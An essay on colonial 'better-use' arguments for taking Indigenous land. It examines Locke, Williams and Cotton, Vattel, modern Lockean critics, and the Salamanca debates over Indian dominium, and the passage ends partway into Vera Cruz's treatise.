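# Whether colonial better-use arguments failed on their facts or on their principle

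## What better-use arguments claimed and how they could fail

A better-use argument is an argument that someone may take land or resources because they would use them better than the present holders do. European colonizers used such arguments to claim Indigenous land in the Americas, Australia and elsewhere, usually alongside other grounds such as royal grant, conquest and purchase. English settlers in New England were making the argument by the 1620s, the philosopher John Locke built it into a theory of property in 1689, and lawyers were still making it before the United States Supreme Court in 1823.

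Few scholars now think the argument justified what colonizers did with it, but they disagree about why it failed. One explanation is that it failed on its facts, because what colonizers said about the land, its holders or the gains was false. Another is that it failed on principle, because better use does not justify taking land, even if every factual claim is true. A third is that the people who stood to gain decided, by their own measure, whose use was better. All three may be right about a particular seizure, but they lead to different conclusions about a claimant who really would get more out of the land and who lets somebody neutral check the figures.

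### The argument in four premises

Colonizers rarely laid the argument out in full. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. The land is unused, or its holders use it badly.
2. We would use it better.
3. Better use gives a right to the land.
4. We may judge that the first two claims are true.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and a traveller could check much of them by looking. Premise 3 is the principle, which no survey of fields could confirm or refute. Premise 4 concerns the judge.

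Early New England writers often asserted premise 1. The historian William Cronon collects examples in *Bounding the Land*, a chapter of his *Changes in the Land* (1983). Francis Higginson wrote that the Indians could not make use of a quarter of the land. Robert Cushman, who defended the Pilgrims' emigration, wrote that the Indians ran over the grass as foxes and wild beasts did, and called their country "spacious and void". A Plymouth colony text in the collection of the research project Linguistic DNA describes the colony's lands as "void of Inhabitants", but the same sentence also records a league of peace with Massasoit, the leader of a neighboring people.

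The premise was not pure invention. The settlers of Massachusetts, in a list of reasons that *Indian Land Cessions in the United States* reprints, pointed out that a plague had emptied the greater part of the country, and epidemics really had killed a great many people there. (They credited God with the plague. Whether survivors and heirs kept a claim to the emptied land is a question they passed over.)

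Improvement was the early modern English word for raising the yield or rent of land, chiefly by enclosing, clearing and tilling it. Waste was land that people called unused because nobody tilled or enclosed it, though others often grazed animals, hunted or gathered there, or burned it. Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), applied the word to any land without pasturage, tillage or planting, so inhabited land could count as waste if nobody worked it in those ways. Colonial officials knew that people used such land. MosaicNC's *November the 27th afternoon*, a record from colonial North Carolina, includes an order on a complaint by an Indian named John King that settlers were denying his people their liberty to hunt. The court ruled that his people could hunt on "all wasteland that is not taken up".

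Terra nullius is Latin for land that belongs to no one. Lawyers applied the label later; the New England colonists wrote of *vacuum domicilium*, roughly an empty dwelling place. Garth Nettheim, in *John Locke*, a teaching page on Australian native title, classes Locke's most famous passage on enclosure under terra nullius. Calling land waste describes only its condition, so it takes a principle to conclude that the land legally belongs to no one.

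Massachusetts wrote premise 4 into law. According to Cronon, the colony's General Court accepted that Indians had a just right to land they had subdued by "possession or improvement". Cyrus Thomas, in *Massachusetts' Policy Toward the Indians*, prints the next part, which declared the remaining land the just right of English people who held grants from the same court. The court therefore decided how much land it could grant. As its authority, it cited Genesis 1:28, God's command to subdue the earth.

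### Three versions of the principle

"Better use gives a right" can mean at least three different things, and writers on both sides slid between them.

The weakest is a no-owner principle, under which unused land has no owner, so whoever first works it may keep it. John Cotton, a minister in Boston, held that in a "vacant soyle" the right belongs to the person who takes possession and farms. John Winthrop, the colony's governor, reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing two rights to land. He held that people had a natural right when they sowed and fed their animals wherever they pleased, and that a superior civil right came with enclosing, planting and keeping cattle. Since the Indians enclosed nothing and had no tame cattle, Winthrop allowed them only the natural right. Cronon observes that in practice this left them the fields that Indian women planted, while the rest was open to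 be claimed.

A need principle goes further. Under it, a people owns only as much of its country as it needs or can use, and others may take the surplus. In *Law of Nations* (1758), quoted in an editorial in the Native American news outlet ICT, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that small nomadic nations could not keep for themselves more land than they needed and were able to settle and cultivate, and that roaming over a country was not true possession of it. He concluded that crowded European peoples could lawfully found colonies on land those nations did not constantly use.

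The strongest claim is the better-user principle, that a better user may take even land that somebody owns and is using. The ICT editorial calls this the "right of the most productive user" and describes some awkward consequences. Factory farms could take over family farms, and factories could take the farmland. Squatters in the California gold rush actually used the doctrine against the holders of Spanish land grants. Tribal businesses that are now among the largest employers in their regions would have a better claim to the land than the struggling farmers nearby, a conclusion that, according to the editorial, probably not many non-Indians would accept.

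Nobody could hold title securely under a better-use rule, which may be why lawyers had little success with it in the Supreme Court. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), they cited Locke and Vattel heavily in their briefs, but Chief Justice John Marshall declined to say whether farmers, merchants and manufacturers have a right "upon abstract principles" to expel hunters from their territory.

Evidence of Indigenous farming affects each version of the better-use argument differently. Suppose archaeologists find old cornfields all over a valley that settlers described as empty. Under the no-owner principle, the discovery defeats the settlers' claim to the fields, because somebody was working that land by the settlers' own standard of work. The woods between the fields need a separate argument. Under the need principle, the discovery weakens the settlers' claim by showing that the people used more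 land than the settlers said. But a people can farm and still hold more land than it needs, so one would also have to ask how much it held and how much it needed. The discovery does not affect the better-user principle, which required only that the newcomer would do more with the land than its holders did. Under that principle, a farmer with a hoe loses the land to a farmer with a plough, just as a hunter does. To weaken such a claim on the facts, one would have to show that the newcomer's use was not really better.

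### Locke's figures

In section 37 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke estimated that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times the provisions of an equally rich acre lying waste in common. He thought the true ratio was nearer a hundred to one, and asked whether a thousand acres of uncultivated American woods would yield as many conveniences as ten equally fertile, well-cultivated acres in Devonshire. In section 40 he expressed the same ratios as labour's share, attributing to it nine-tenths of the useful products of the earth or, properly reckoned, ninety-nine hundredths of most of them. In section 43 he compared an acre of English wheat, worth £5 a year to mankind, with an equally fertile American acre worth perhaps less than a penny. He gave the ratio as "not 1/1000", a slight rounding, since £5 was 1,200 pence.

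These figures are guesses. Locke's comparison in section 43 values an Indian's whole profit from an acre at what it would sell for in England, which is an odd way to value food eaten in America. We can accept the ten-to-one ratio for the sake of argument, because Locke's use of it is more interesting than its accuracy. He wrote that someone who encloses ten acres and lives from them as well as he could have lived from a hundred in common "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind".

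If an acre in common yields one unit of provisions a year, a man living from a hundred common acres gets 100 units. If he encloses ten of them and each now yields ten units, he still gets 100 and no longer needs the other ninety, which other people can use. Nobody has lost anything, and Locke's sentence is true.

The claim is true of a man who was already living from the hundred acres and withdraws to ten, but a settler arriving from England was living from none of them. Suppose a family lives from the hundred acres and the settler encloses ten. He gets 100 units from his ten acres, and the family gets 90 from the remaining ninety. Total output has risen from 100 to 190 units, so mankind as a whole is better off, but the family is a tenth poorer. The settler has taken ten acres from the family, and the ninety they have left were already theirs.

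Raising the ratio doesn't help the family. At a hundred to one, the newcomer's ten acres yield 1,000 units and the total rises to 1,090, while the family still has 90. A larger improvement leaves more to share, but it doesn't determine whether anyone shares it.

The newcomer could share his crop with the family. At Locke's lower ratio, ten units a year would make them whole and leave him 90. Or he could teach them to farm his way, after which eleven tilled acres would feed them better than the original hundred did. The Massachusetts settlers made almost exactly this second claim in their list of reasons, saying that the natives were learning from them to improve a part of the land to more use than they had formerly got from the whole. The settlers called this a "valuable purchase" and said they came in with the natives' good leave. If the natives did agree to give up land in return for something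 they valued, the settlers' title would rest on that bargain and not on their being better farmers. If the natives never agreed, or did not want to live by tillage, the promised benefit was a payment the settlers had set by themselves.

The arithmetic also works only if the newcomer stops at ten acres. Locke thought he would stop there if there were no money, because he would have no reason to enclose more than his family could consume. With money, he can sell the surplus and enclose more. Locke accepted these larger holdings because, he argued, people had tacitly consented to them by agreeing to use gold and silver. A newcomer who grows tobacco for export might enclose all hundred acres, which would raise output to 1,000 units but leave nothing for anyone else.

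Locke limited the right to enclose. The encloser had to leave "enough, and as good" for others, and section 34 ruled out meddling with land that someone else's labour had already improved, which is hard to reconcile with a better-user principle. In section 35 he also protected English commons, since the commoners held them by compact and nobody could enclose a part without the consent of the rest. He thought America was different because its inhabitants had not joined in the use of money, and great tracts lay waste beyond what they did or could use (section 45). This argument is closest to the need principle, and it depends heavily on facts. The ICT editorial points out that Locke elsewhere mentioned wampompeke, the shell beads that served as a currency in New England. Cronon also quotes Roger Williams as saying that the Indians were "very exact and punctuall" about the bounds of their lands,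 which is evidence of compact if agreed boundaries are a sign of it.

### Cotton and Williams in Massachusetts

Williams, a minister, reached Massachusetts in 1631. While living at Plymouth, he wrote that the English monarchy had no right to grant Indian land, according to the Native Northeast Portal's *Williams, Roger*. He fled the two colonies in the winter of 1636, fearing prosecution for his religious and political beliefs. Williams argued with Cotton and the colony's other defenders half a century before Locke published, and their dispute already included most of the arguments in the better-use debate.

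The occasion was partly practical. Cronon explains that Williams was trying to protect the town of Salem's claim to land that it had obtained from Indians and not from the Crown. For the Indians to have sold land, they must have owned it. (Colonists who relied on purchases had this problem generally. The Massachusetts law that declared unsubdued land English also forbade anyone to buy land from an Indian without the court's licence, an odd thing to regulate if the Indians had little to sell.)

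Williams gave two replies to the claim that the land was vacant. His factual reply was that the Indians used all of it. They hunted over the whole country and burned off the underwood once or twice a year to make the hunting easier, and Williams counted the burning as an improvement. Other English observers had noticed the results. Ann Daly's *Land Use Differences in Native and English Communities* describes English fur traders who thought the forests looked carefully managed and compared them to parks and hunting grounds at home. This reply denies that the colonists' principle applied to the land, without challenging the principle itself.

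Williams's consistency reply started from those parks. The king of England and the nobles held great forests for game, and no hungry farmer could lawfully move in on the ground that he would grow more wheat there. If the English could take Indian hunting grounds because they were unimproved, the Indians could take the royal game parks for the same reason. This argument would hold even if Indians had never burned the woods and the land was as untouched as Cotton supposed, because the colonists would still have been applying a rule to Indians that they would not apply to an English lord.

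An argument from consistency can show that an opponent doesn't really hold a principle, but it cannot show that the principle is false. Someone who strongly opposed game parks could have applied the principle to both Indian hunting land and the parks. Cotton's side did not. Cotton published a reply to Williams, *The bloudy tenent, washed, and made white*, in London in 1647, but Cronon credits the answer about hunting land to Williams's opponents as a group.

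They answered first that English parks were not only for hunting, because their owners also cut timber and raised cattle there. This factual distinction is weak and rests mostly on the cattle, since Cronon describes Indian villagers cutting birchbark and chestnut for canoes and gathering wild plants and sedges wherever these grew on village land.

Their other answer was that the king and nobles served the commonwealth in ways that justified their large unpeopled holdings. This abandons the original argument, because it lets a lord keep idle land for his public service rather than for using the land well. Once service counts, the opponents would also have had to ask what the sachems, the leaders of the Indian villages, did for their own people. Sachems protected their followers, for example, and lost them to other sachems if they governed harshly.

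The opponents closed by denying that people could hold a just title to "so vast a Continent" if they did nothing with millions of its acres except burn them "for pastime". The appeal to vastness is an argument from need, whereas Cotton had started with an argument about land that had no owner. "Pastime" was also the wrong word for people who ate what they hunted, though it did fit the hunting of English lords.

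### Supposing the facts were true

Williams's two replies suggest testing any better-use argument by asking whether the taking would have been right if the facts had been as claimed.

Whether better-use arguments failed on their facts or on their principle depends on the version of the principle. If the Massachusetts woods had been empty, with nobody hunting in them, burning them or counting on them for a bad winter, a settler who cleared a field there would have taken it from no one, and most people would let him keep it. If they are right, Cotton's argument failed on its facts.

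Suppose instead that a people held four times the land it used, as Higginson implied. Opinions will differ, largely over what counts as need. Need might cover only this year's food, or also land for grandchildren and some distance from strangers.

Suppose a family lives from all of its hundred acres, a newcomer would get ten times as much from every acre, and a disinterested surveyor confirms both facts. If it would still be wrong to put the family off the land, the better-use argument fails on principle, and seeing this requires no evidence about cornfields or burned underwood.

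## The view that the principle was sound but misapplied

Someone who rejects the better-user principle can still think that people come to own land by using it. Use might make someone the owner of unowned land without giving a better farmer any claim to land that someone already owns. Philosophers in Locke's tradition often hold this view. They think the colonists misapplied a reasonable idea about ownership, though they disagree about how badly.

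### Why use might give title

Locke started from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so he had to explain how one person could own part of it. Nobody could ask all of mankind for permission. If announcing a claim were enough, the first person ashore could claim a continent. Requiring people to work the land they claim keeps claims to a sensible size, because a family can clear and plant only so much.

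The size of claims matters because land is finite. Singer, in *Original Acquisition of Property*, compares the problem to a child who takes all the cookies before a younger sister gets any. Suppose a hundred families land on an empty island with a thousand good plots, work one plot each, and claim all thousand. When a second ship arrives, its passengers must pay rent, work for wages or sail on. The 900 idle plots give the first families nothing except this power over the newcomers.

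Labour also seems to give a claim to land that mere presence doesn't. If somebody takes a field that a woman spent two summers clearing of stones, she loses the benefit of that work, which is far more than a man who once walked across the field would lose.

Applied evenly, the principle also counts against kings' grants of land that no English person had seen, let alone worked. Smith (2018) argues in *One Body of People* that under Locke's theory not even an imperial power could own the vast uncultivated tracts of America.

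### Flanagan's version of the agricultural argument

The political scientist Thomas Flanagan (1989), in *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation*, examined Winthrop's, Locke's and Vattel's versions of the colonists' argument and concluded that it was at least consistent with the natural-rights philosophy behind it.

The argument combines the no-owner principle with an appeal to need. It holds that Indians had not permanently enclosed and farmed most of their country and did not need all of it, so anyone, Indian or European, could appropriate the rest. A colonist who relies on this argument has to leave Indian fields alone. Because the right to appropriate is equal, he also has to respect an Indian's fence if the Indian encloses part of the same woods first.

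Flanagan also found that the argument applied to only a small portion of the land Europeans acquired, and he thought sovereignty was the issue that needed more work. A settler who clears an unowned plot comes to own it, but it is hard to see how that gives him the right to govern. A Frenchman who buys a farm in Devon doesn't bring Devon under French law. In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that foreigners could take uncultivated land inside another people's territory, but that the original people kept sovereignty over it.

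Flanagan's article defends the agricultural argument only in a loose sense. After Nicholas Griffin published a critical reply, Flanagan answered that he had not proposed the argument as a satisfactory justification for the seizure of North America. A hostile review in Quill & Quire quotes a later, less guarded book of his as calling colonization "inevitable" and "justifiable", but on the different ground that European civilization was thousands of years more advanced. Others defend the agricultural argument outright. A contributor to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, follows the nineteenth-century anarchist Lysander Spooner in holding that Indians never appropriated their hunting grounds, because they had not mixed their labour with them.

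Griffin (1989), in *Reply to Professor Flanagan*, objected that the Indians had already appropriated the land, so the settlers were doing something more like "second-hand original appropriation". He also thought Flanagan should have asked whether one group has the right to demand that another change its way of life to solve the first group's problems.

Griffin's question exposes a weakness in the equal right, which lets both peoples take land by the same method even though the method suits only one of them. An Englishman who exercises the right gets the farm he came for. An Indian who exercises it also gets a farm, but each new fence, including his own, leaves less open country for hunting. A rule that gave land to whoever hunted over it would have been equally open to both peoples, but the settlers probably would not have thought it fair.

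### What Locke meant to license

Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant to justify dispossession. Barbara Arneil reads the *Second Treatise* as a defence of England's colonial policy, and James Tully reads it similarly. The American Conservative's *Misreading Locke* agrees that Locke built his account of property at least partly to justify the seizure of Indian land. It argues that, on a strict Lockean view, the settlers who farmed, mined or grazed the land were its first legitimate owners. The philosopher Kathy Squadrito compared Tully's reading with a more generous one and found that the latter did not adequately portray Locke's attitude toward American Indians.

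Smith defends Locke largely by pointing to his work for Carolina. From 1668 to 1675 Locke was secretary to the colony's Proprietors, the English lords who owned it. The Proprietors barred settlers from taking up land within two and a half miles of an Indian village, and they obtained written title to the land they wanted from the people who claimed it. They also scolded the colonists, who relied on Indian corn and claimed large tracts before they could plant them. Smith therefore thinks Locke had bad settlers in mind when he contrasted "the industrious and rational" with "the quarrelsome and contentious".

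This evidence is a problem for Richard Tuck's view that Locke was writing against William Penn's generosity in paying Indians for Pennsylvania, because Locke's own employers were paying too. But it doesn't show that Locke thought they had to pay. Smith quotes a biographer of Lord Shaftesbury, the leading Proprietor, as saying that buying was "more humane, cheaper, and less troublesome" than conquest, and the last two of those reasons are practical. Smith also accepts that Locke thought much of inland America was open to enclosure, and thinks Locke expected the continent to have room for both farms and hunting grounds.

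*John Locke on the Possession of Land*, by Corcoran, relies on later chapters of the *Second Treatise*, where Locke held that even a just conqueror does not acquire the land of the people he defeats, and that their descendants keep a right to their ancestors' possessions. Corcoran also objects to the habit of reading *vacuum domicilium* into Locke. He traces the phrase to Winthrop and one or two others, and notes that New England colonists were buying land from Indians for decades before Locke published.

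Locke can't have inspired Cotton's sermon, which was preached before Locke was born. The chapters on conquest are a weaker defence of Locke. They protect whatever a people owns, but the chapter on property determines what that is. Corcoran quotes section 184 against conquerors, yet in the same section Locke added that where there is more land than the inhabitants "possess and make use of", anyone may use the waste. Under this rule, a hunting people could have kept its villages and fields but lost most of its land.

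Locke probably wanted Indians left in peace on the land they worked, but probably also thought that much of the rest was free to take. Later writers drew on the second, harsher view. Smith cites Mark Goldie's finding that, after Locke's death, authors routinely credited him with the view that prior occupants must yield to settled agriculture.

### The charge that colonists broke their own rule

Whatever Locke intended, a biased author can state a good rule and then misapply it. Ferguson and Veneziani (2020) build on this point in *Territorial rights and colonial wrongs*, asking whether someone who believes in ownership by acquisition can consistently condemn colonialism. They leave aside whether that belief is true.

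On one account, territorial rights are a bundle of rights to control the land and resources of an area, to make law there, and to decide who and what crosses its borders. People who justly acquire unowned land make it their property, and their territorial rights rest on that property. Colonizers who seized such land therefore did something like theft. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of colonialism would have to show that Indigenous peoples had never acquired the land, that they held more than they were entitled to, or that they had validly transferred it.

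Valid transfer is the least plausible of these defences. In 1621 Dutch merchants seeking nutmeg killed or enslaved 10,000 to 15,000 people in the Banda Islands. Elsewhere colonizers signed treaties but rarely kept them, and people who sign to save their lives have not freely consented.

One could keep Locke's test for acquiring land and argue that Indigenous peoples met it. Bishop (1997), in *Locke's Theory of Original Appropriation and the Right of Settlement*, argues this for the hunting grounds of the Iroquois and neighbouring peoples, treating restraint in hunting as a way of caring for the land. Scholars disagree about how much restraint these peoples practised, but Bishop thinks any level of care would satisfy Locke's argument. He also thinks it does not matter if the restraint collapsed once Europeans were buying furs, because by then the hunters already owned the grounds. Gregory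 (2026), in *The Disease Locke Spread*, an undergraduate thesis, argues that both patterned hunting restraint and prescribed burning, the deliberate use of fire to manage vegetation, are improvements by labour in Locke's sense.

Burning is easier to count as labour, since it takes work and changes what grows. Restraint is less obviously labour because it consists mostly of leaving things alone, but English farmers also left fields fallow for the sake of a later harvest, and their neighbours did not consider those fields vacant.

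Ferguson and Veneziani agree that the colonists' factual claims were largely prejudice, but they think the strict tests of ownership were bad too. If owners had to use their property continuously, nobody would own the keepsakes in their attic, and nature reserves would belong to no one. If labour alone established ownership, a man who had ploughed a huge tract once could keep it idle forever while his neighbours had nothing.

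Their remedy is to ask less of the test. It needs only to link particular people to particular land. A separate rule, called a proviso, limits how much anyone may hold, and the justification of property comes from moral argument elsewhere. They cite the philosopher A. John Simmons, for whom people can acquire land by incorporating it into their "purposive activities", which include hunting, fishing and seasonal migration. At the limit, it would be enough to stake a claim that others can recognize, by a notice, a barrier or a public declaration. Indigenous peoples who resisted settlement, often by force, made their claims plain. (Resistance shows that a people claimed the land when the settlers came, though it is weaker evidence of how far the claim extended beforehand.)

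Because the test is so easy to meet, the proviso has to stop a small band from claiming half a continent. Critics of acquisition theories suggest a proviso based on need, under which holders must give up land when needy newcomers arrive. Ferguson and Veneziani answer with a story in which Bob, who is well off, leaves his house and sits on Alice's front step until he is hungry. Alice might feed him out of charity, but she doesn't owe him part of her house. The story is a good reply to people who make themselves needy, but a weaker one to a labourer who left England because he had no land there.

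The proviso they prefer concerns fair shares, and they test the strictest kind, which allows each person only an equal share of the world's resources. They argue that Indigenous peoples did not exceed it, because the colonizing nations controlled greater resources at home. By acreage this looks wrong. England in 1600 had around four million people on 32 million acres, or about eight acres each. Cronon puts New England's Indian population at that date between 70,000 and 100,000, on roughly 40 million acres, which comes to at least 400 acres each. The claim has to rest on what the land and other resources were worth, and people can value those in many ways. (By Locke's ratio of a thousand to one, 400 acres in Indian hands were worth less than half an English acre, so a colonist who believed Locke could hardly complain that the Indians had too much.)

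Ferguson and Veneziani have two better replies that don't depend on the count. First, a landless Englishman had a claim on compatriots who held more than their fair share before he had one on the Wampanoag. Second, if a people held too much, it owed only the excess, but colonizers took entire territories and left the inhabitants far less than a fair share.

### Peoples who used land lightly

Suppose a people cross a dry valley once every few years and never set foot on the mountain above it because the mountain is sacred. They don't plant, burn or tend anything in either place. A colonist who reports that nobody works this land is right about the facts.

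If labour gives title, the people's claim to the valley is weak and their claim to the mountain is even weaker. This is a serious problem for Lockean critics of colonialism. Their view explains very well why old cornfields and traces of deliberate burning matter, since these show that the colonists took land somebody had earned, but it also makes a people's title depend on finding such traces. A people on poor land, who have to range widely because no single place will feed them for long, would have the weakest claim, even though losing their land would harm them most.

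Lowering the threshold for use solves part of this problem. Another article in Mises Wire observes that disturbing places kept for hunting, fishing or gathering often makes no sense given their purpose, so leaving them undisturbed can be part of using them. Simmons's purposive activities would cover the valley, since crossing it is part of how the people live. The mountain is harder to include. A staked claim could cover it if outsiders understood the claim, but Ferguson and Veneziani concede that such signals may have failed in some cases involving nomadic peoples. And once a recognizable claim is enough, ownership depends mostly on being first and rather little on use, so the critic has given up much of what made the original principle attractive.

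Collective acquisition offers a different kind of protection. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, a contemporary of Locke, held that when a people occupies a region as a whole, the parts without a private owner belong to the whole people. Their claim then doesn't depend on labour in every acre, just as a farmer's claim doesn't depend on having ploughed every corner of the farm. Smith thinks Locke was arguing against this view because it let a group hold uncultivated land merely by agreement among its members. Yet Locke accepted agreement as enough to protect an English common. The Mises Wire article reports that the Indians of the Northeast held territory as groups, with individuals and kin groups occupying particular areas inside it, which looks much like what Pufendorf described. But his view needs a boundary. It doesn't determine whether the mountain lies inside the people's country, and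 a group could claim too much land.

The remaining reply is that title depends on history under an acquisition theory, so a newcomer who could grow ten times as much has arrived too late. Ferguson and Veneziani argue that earlier conquests among Indigenous peoples do not excuse colonizers either, because a colonizer who takes a valley from the people who stole it still owes it to the victims. *Misreading Locke* instead cites David Hume's remark that all title to land, traced back far enough, rests on fraud and injustice, and concludes that time and positive law make property legitimate. If that is right, the Lockean critics' argument fails along with the colonists', because a settler's title would improve with age however it began.

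Even Locke did not make titles permanent. He held that if the grass in an enclosure rotted on the ground, the land counted as waste again and others could take it. But losing land through neglect is different from losing it to a better farmer, because whether people still use a valley depends on what they do there, not on whether someone else arrives who could farm it better.

The concern about idle land still applies after somebody has acquired it, though. Leaving the island's 900 plots empty harms the second ship's passengers just as much if the first families claimed them a century ago. Ferguson and Veneziani accept this, which is why their proviso limits what people may keep as well as what they may take. A newcomer could therefore have a claim on a real surplus. His claim would depend on how little he had and how much the holders had, so a landless man who farmed badly might have a claim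 that a rich man who farmed superbly would not.

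## The Salamanca view that ownership survives alleged inferiority

Lockeans ask what a people did to make land its own. A century and a half before Locke published, Spanish theologians were debating the more basic question of whether the Indians could own anything at all. If the Indians were too sinful or too stupid to be owners, then how they used the land didn't matter, and anyone could take even a well-kept farm from them.

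The question became pressing after Spain conquered Mexico and Peru. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar who held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca, asked by what right the Indians had come under Spanish rule in his public lecture *On the Indians Lately Discovered* (1539), usually called *De Indis*. He began by defending his right to ask. Some people thought the inquiry presumptuous, since the kings of Spain were conscientious men with good advisers, and no king could feel secure if he had to trace every title back to its origin. Vitoria replied that he had reason to doubt because he had heard of massacres and of princes stripped of their rule.

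The word at issue was *dominium*, the scholastic term for rightful ownership and rule. According to *Alonso de la Veracruz* (Quijano Velasco, 2017), the Salamanca theologian Domingo de Soto used it for property in things, jurisdiction over free people, and the mastery that rational beings have over their own actions. A critic of the Indians could move from one of these senses to another, arguing that someone who cannot govern his own conduct is unfit to govern a town, and so cannot own a field.

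Vitoria asked separately whether the Indians had owned their possessions in private law and whether any of them had been true princes over others in public law. A Spaniard who wanted to rule Mexico needed an answer to the second question because, as Flanagan recognized, a right to clear a plot of land does not include a right to govern.

### Sin, unbelief and lack of reason

Vitoria started from the fact that the Indians peaceably possessed their goods and lands when the Spaniards arrived, so anyone who wanted to disturb that possession had to show cause. He thought the only possible causes were that the Indians were sinners or unbelievers, or that they lacked sound minds or reason.

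Some medieval writers, including the English reformer John Wycliffe, had held that dominium depends on God's grace, so that a person in mortal sin owns nothing. The Council of Constance had condemned this view a century earlier, and Vitoria agreed with the council. (A rule that dispossessed every sinner would have left few landowners in Seville.)

Vitoria argued that unbelief did not stop the Indians from owning property. Church law punished heresy with confiscation, but he held that even a heretic remains an owner in conscience until a court condemns him, and that a Catholic in Germany could lawfully buy land from one. Indians who had never heard of Christ had a stronger claim, because they had committed no offence by not believing in him. Christians also accepted that Muslims and Jews, whom Vitoria called persistent enemies of Christianity, owned their property. He thought it would be harsh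 to deny the same to the Indians, who had done no wrong.

The argument from lack of reason was harder to answer, because Vitoria accepted that creatures wholly without reason cannot own anything. He argued that dominium is a right and that only a creature that can be wronged has rights. Keeping a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, and cutting the grass a stag eats is not theft, as it would be if the stag owned the grass.

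Vitoria thought young children could be wronged even though they do not yet have the use of reason. They can also inherit. A guardian manages a ward's property without owning it, and since nobody else owns it, it must belong to the ward. Vitoria also thought that a boy exists for his own sake, while an animal exists for the sake of something else.

Vitoria next considered people of permanently unsound mind, who have no hope of ever gaining the use of reason. He concluded that they too can apparently have dominium, because they can suffer wrong. Perhaps the law only keeps a child's property safe for the future adult, but that can't explain ownership by people who will never gain reason. Vitoria was less sure about this case, and left lawyers to decide whether such people could be owners in civil law.

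The test of suffering wrong looks a little circular. Taking a field from a child wrongs the child only if the field was the child's, which is what Vitoria was trying to prove. He could reply that beating or starving a child also wrongs it, but this shows only that a child has some rights, not that it can own property. The guardianship example supports his conclusion better, because his opponents already accepted that wards own property and that guardians who take it for themselves are thieves.

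Vitoria turned to what the Indians were actually like only after all this. He said they were not of unsound mind, whatever the lawyers decided about people who were. They had orderly polities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops, a system of exchange and a kind of religion, all of which require reason. If they seemed stupid, he mostly blamed their upbringing, and he remarked that many Spanish peasants also differed little from brutes.

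This last step rests on reports from a continent Vitoria had never visited, and worse reports could have overturned it. The earlier steps depend on almost no facts about the Indians. Under the argument about sin, the Indians would still own their fields even if a colonist proved that every one of them was an idolater and a drunkard. Vitoria made the same point about intelligence, writing that nobody could deny the Indians dominium even if they were as "inept and stupid" as people alleged.

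Whether the Indians were in fact like children matters more for rule than for property. A child can own a farm but needs a regent to govern an inherited kingdom. If the Indians had been like children, the argument that wards can own property would have protected their fields and goods but left someone else to govern them. Vitoria therefore needed the evidence of their magistrates and laws to show that Indian princes had ruled in their own right.

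Vitoria's opponents also cited Aristotle, who held that some people are slaves by nature because they are better fitted to serve than to rule. Vitoria took this to mean that such people benefit from being governed, as sons benefit from having parents. He argued that it gave nobody permission to seize the property of the less intelligent, and that the wise could not use their wisdom to claim power over others.

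Having established that the Indians owned their lands, Vitoria rejected the claim from discovery in a few lines. Only things without an owner go to whoever first occupies them, so discovery alone gave Spain no more right to America than it would have given the Indians to Spain if they had sailed there instead.

### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

The argument about intelligence continued in 1550, when Charles V called a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could lawfully conquer the Indians first and preach to them afterwards. The panel heard Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican and former bishop of Chiapa who had once held Indian labourers.

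Sepúlveda argued that the more perfect should rule the less perfect, as the soul rules the body and adults rule children, and that both gain from the arrangement. He thought the Spaniards so far surpassed the Indians in prudence that the Indians ought to accept Spanish rule, and that Spain could justly make war on them if they refused. In his dialogue *Democrates secundus* he dismissed the evidence of their towns and commerce, which in his view proved only that they were not bears or monkeys. (He had other grounds as well, including idolatry and human sacrifice.)

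The argument has the same form as the better-user principle but concerns government instead of land. Sepúlveda insisted he was defending Spanish rule, not the theft of Indian property, which would make his conclusion narrower than the conquerors'. But he also accepted that victors in a just war may take the goods of those who resist, so a people that refused to be ruled by the wiser could also lose its land.

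Las Casas replied partly on the facts. In the *Apology* that he read to the panel, he distinguished several meanings of "barbarian". A people might be called barbarian because it was cruel, had no writing or was not Christian, and none of these made it incapable of governing itself. Aristotle's natural slaves, by contrast, were wild, solitary people who lived without laws. Las Casas thought such people were very rare, because God would not have made a large part of mankind defective, and he described Indian cities, laws and crafts at length to show that the Indians were not among them.

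He also attacked the principle. He argued that if superior wisdom justified conquest, any nation could attack its neighbour on the pretext of being wiser, and the Turks could do so with as much right as the Spaniards. Like Roger Williams's argument about the king's game parks, this reply would hold even if the Indians were less prudent than the Spaniards, because it depends on whether Spain would accept the rule if another nation used it against Spain.

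The panel never issued a joint ruling, and both men claimed to have won.

Alonso de la Vera Cruz, an Augustinian friar who had studied under Vitoria, added another argument from Mexico. Aguilar Espinosa, in *La idea de dominio en el pensamiento filosofico politico*, explains that Vera Cruz repeated the points about children and people of unsound mind, then argued that two of the colonists' accusations contradicted each other. The colonists said that the Indians were too witless to own anything, and also that the Indians' vices justified war. But witless creatures cannot sin, so if the Indians deserved blame for drunkenness and incest, they had enough reason to be owners. Vera Cruz accepted that most Indians might be less shrewd than Spaniards, but thought this did not affect their right to own.

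### Vera Cruz on land left untilled

An argument that the Indians could own land still leaves open which land they owned. Vitoria wrote of their possessions in the first part of *De Indis* but didn't say whether these included unploughed woods and pastures. Vera Cruz could hardly avoid the question, because the Spaniards around him wanted such land for their cattle.

Vera Cruz had lived in New Spain since 1536 and had learned the Tarascan language of Michoacán. Quijano Velasco describes Vera Cruz's close relations with Antonio Huitziméngari, the province's Indian governor, who had been his pupil for a time. When the University of Mexico opened in 1553, Vera Cruz taught theology there and lectured on Indian dominium. He expanded the lecture into a treatise over the next few years, but he had trouble with the Inquisition, and nobody printed the treatise until the twentieth century.

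*Dubia I a VI de la Relectio de dominio* (Alvarez Gallardo and Castillo Gómez Crespo) gives the Latin text of the first six questions with a Spanish translation. The third question is whether a Spaniard who holds an encomienda, a Crown grant of the right to an Indian community's tribute, may take the community's land as he likes, even if it is untilled, to graze his herds or grow his grain.

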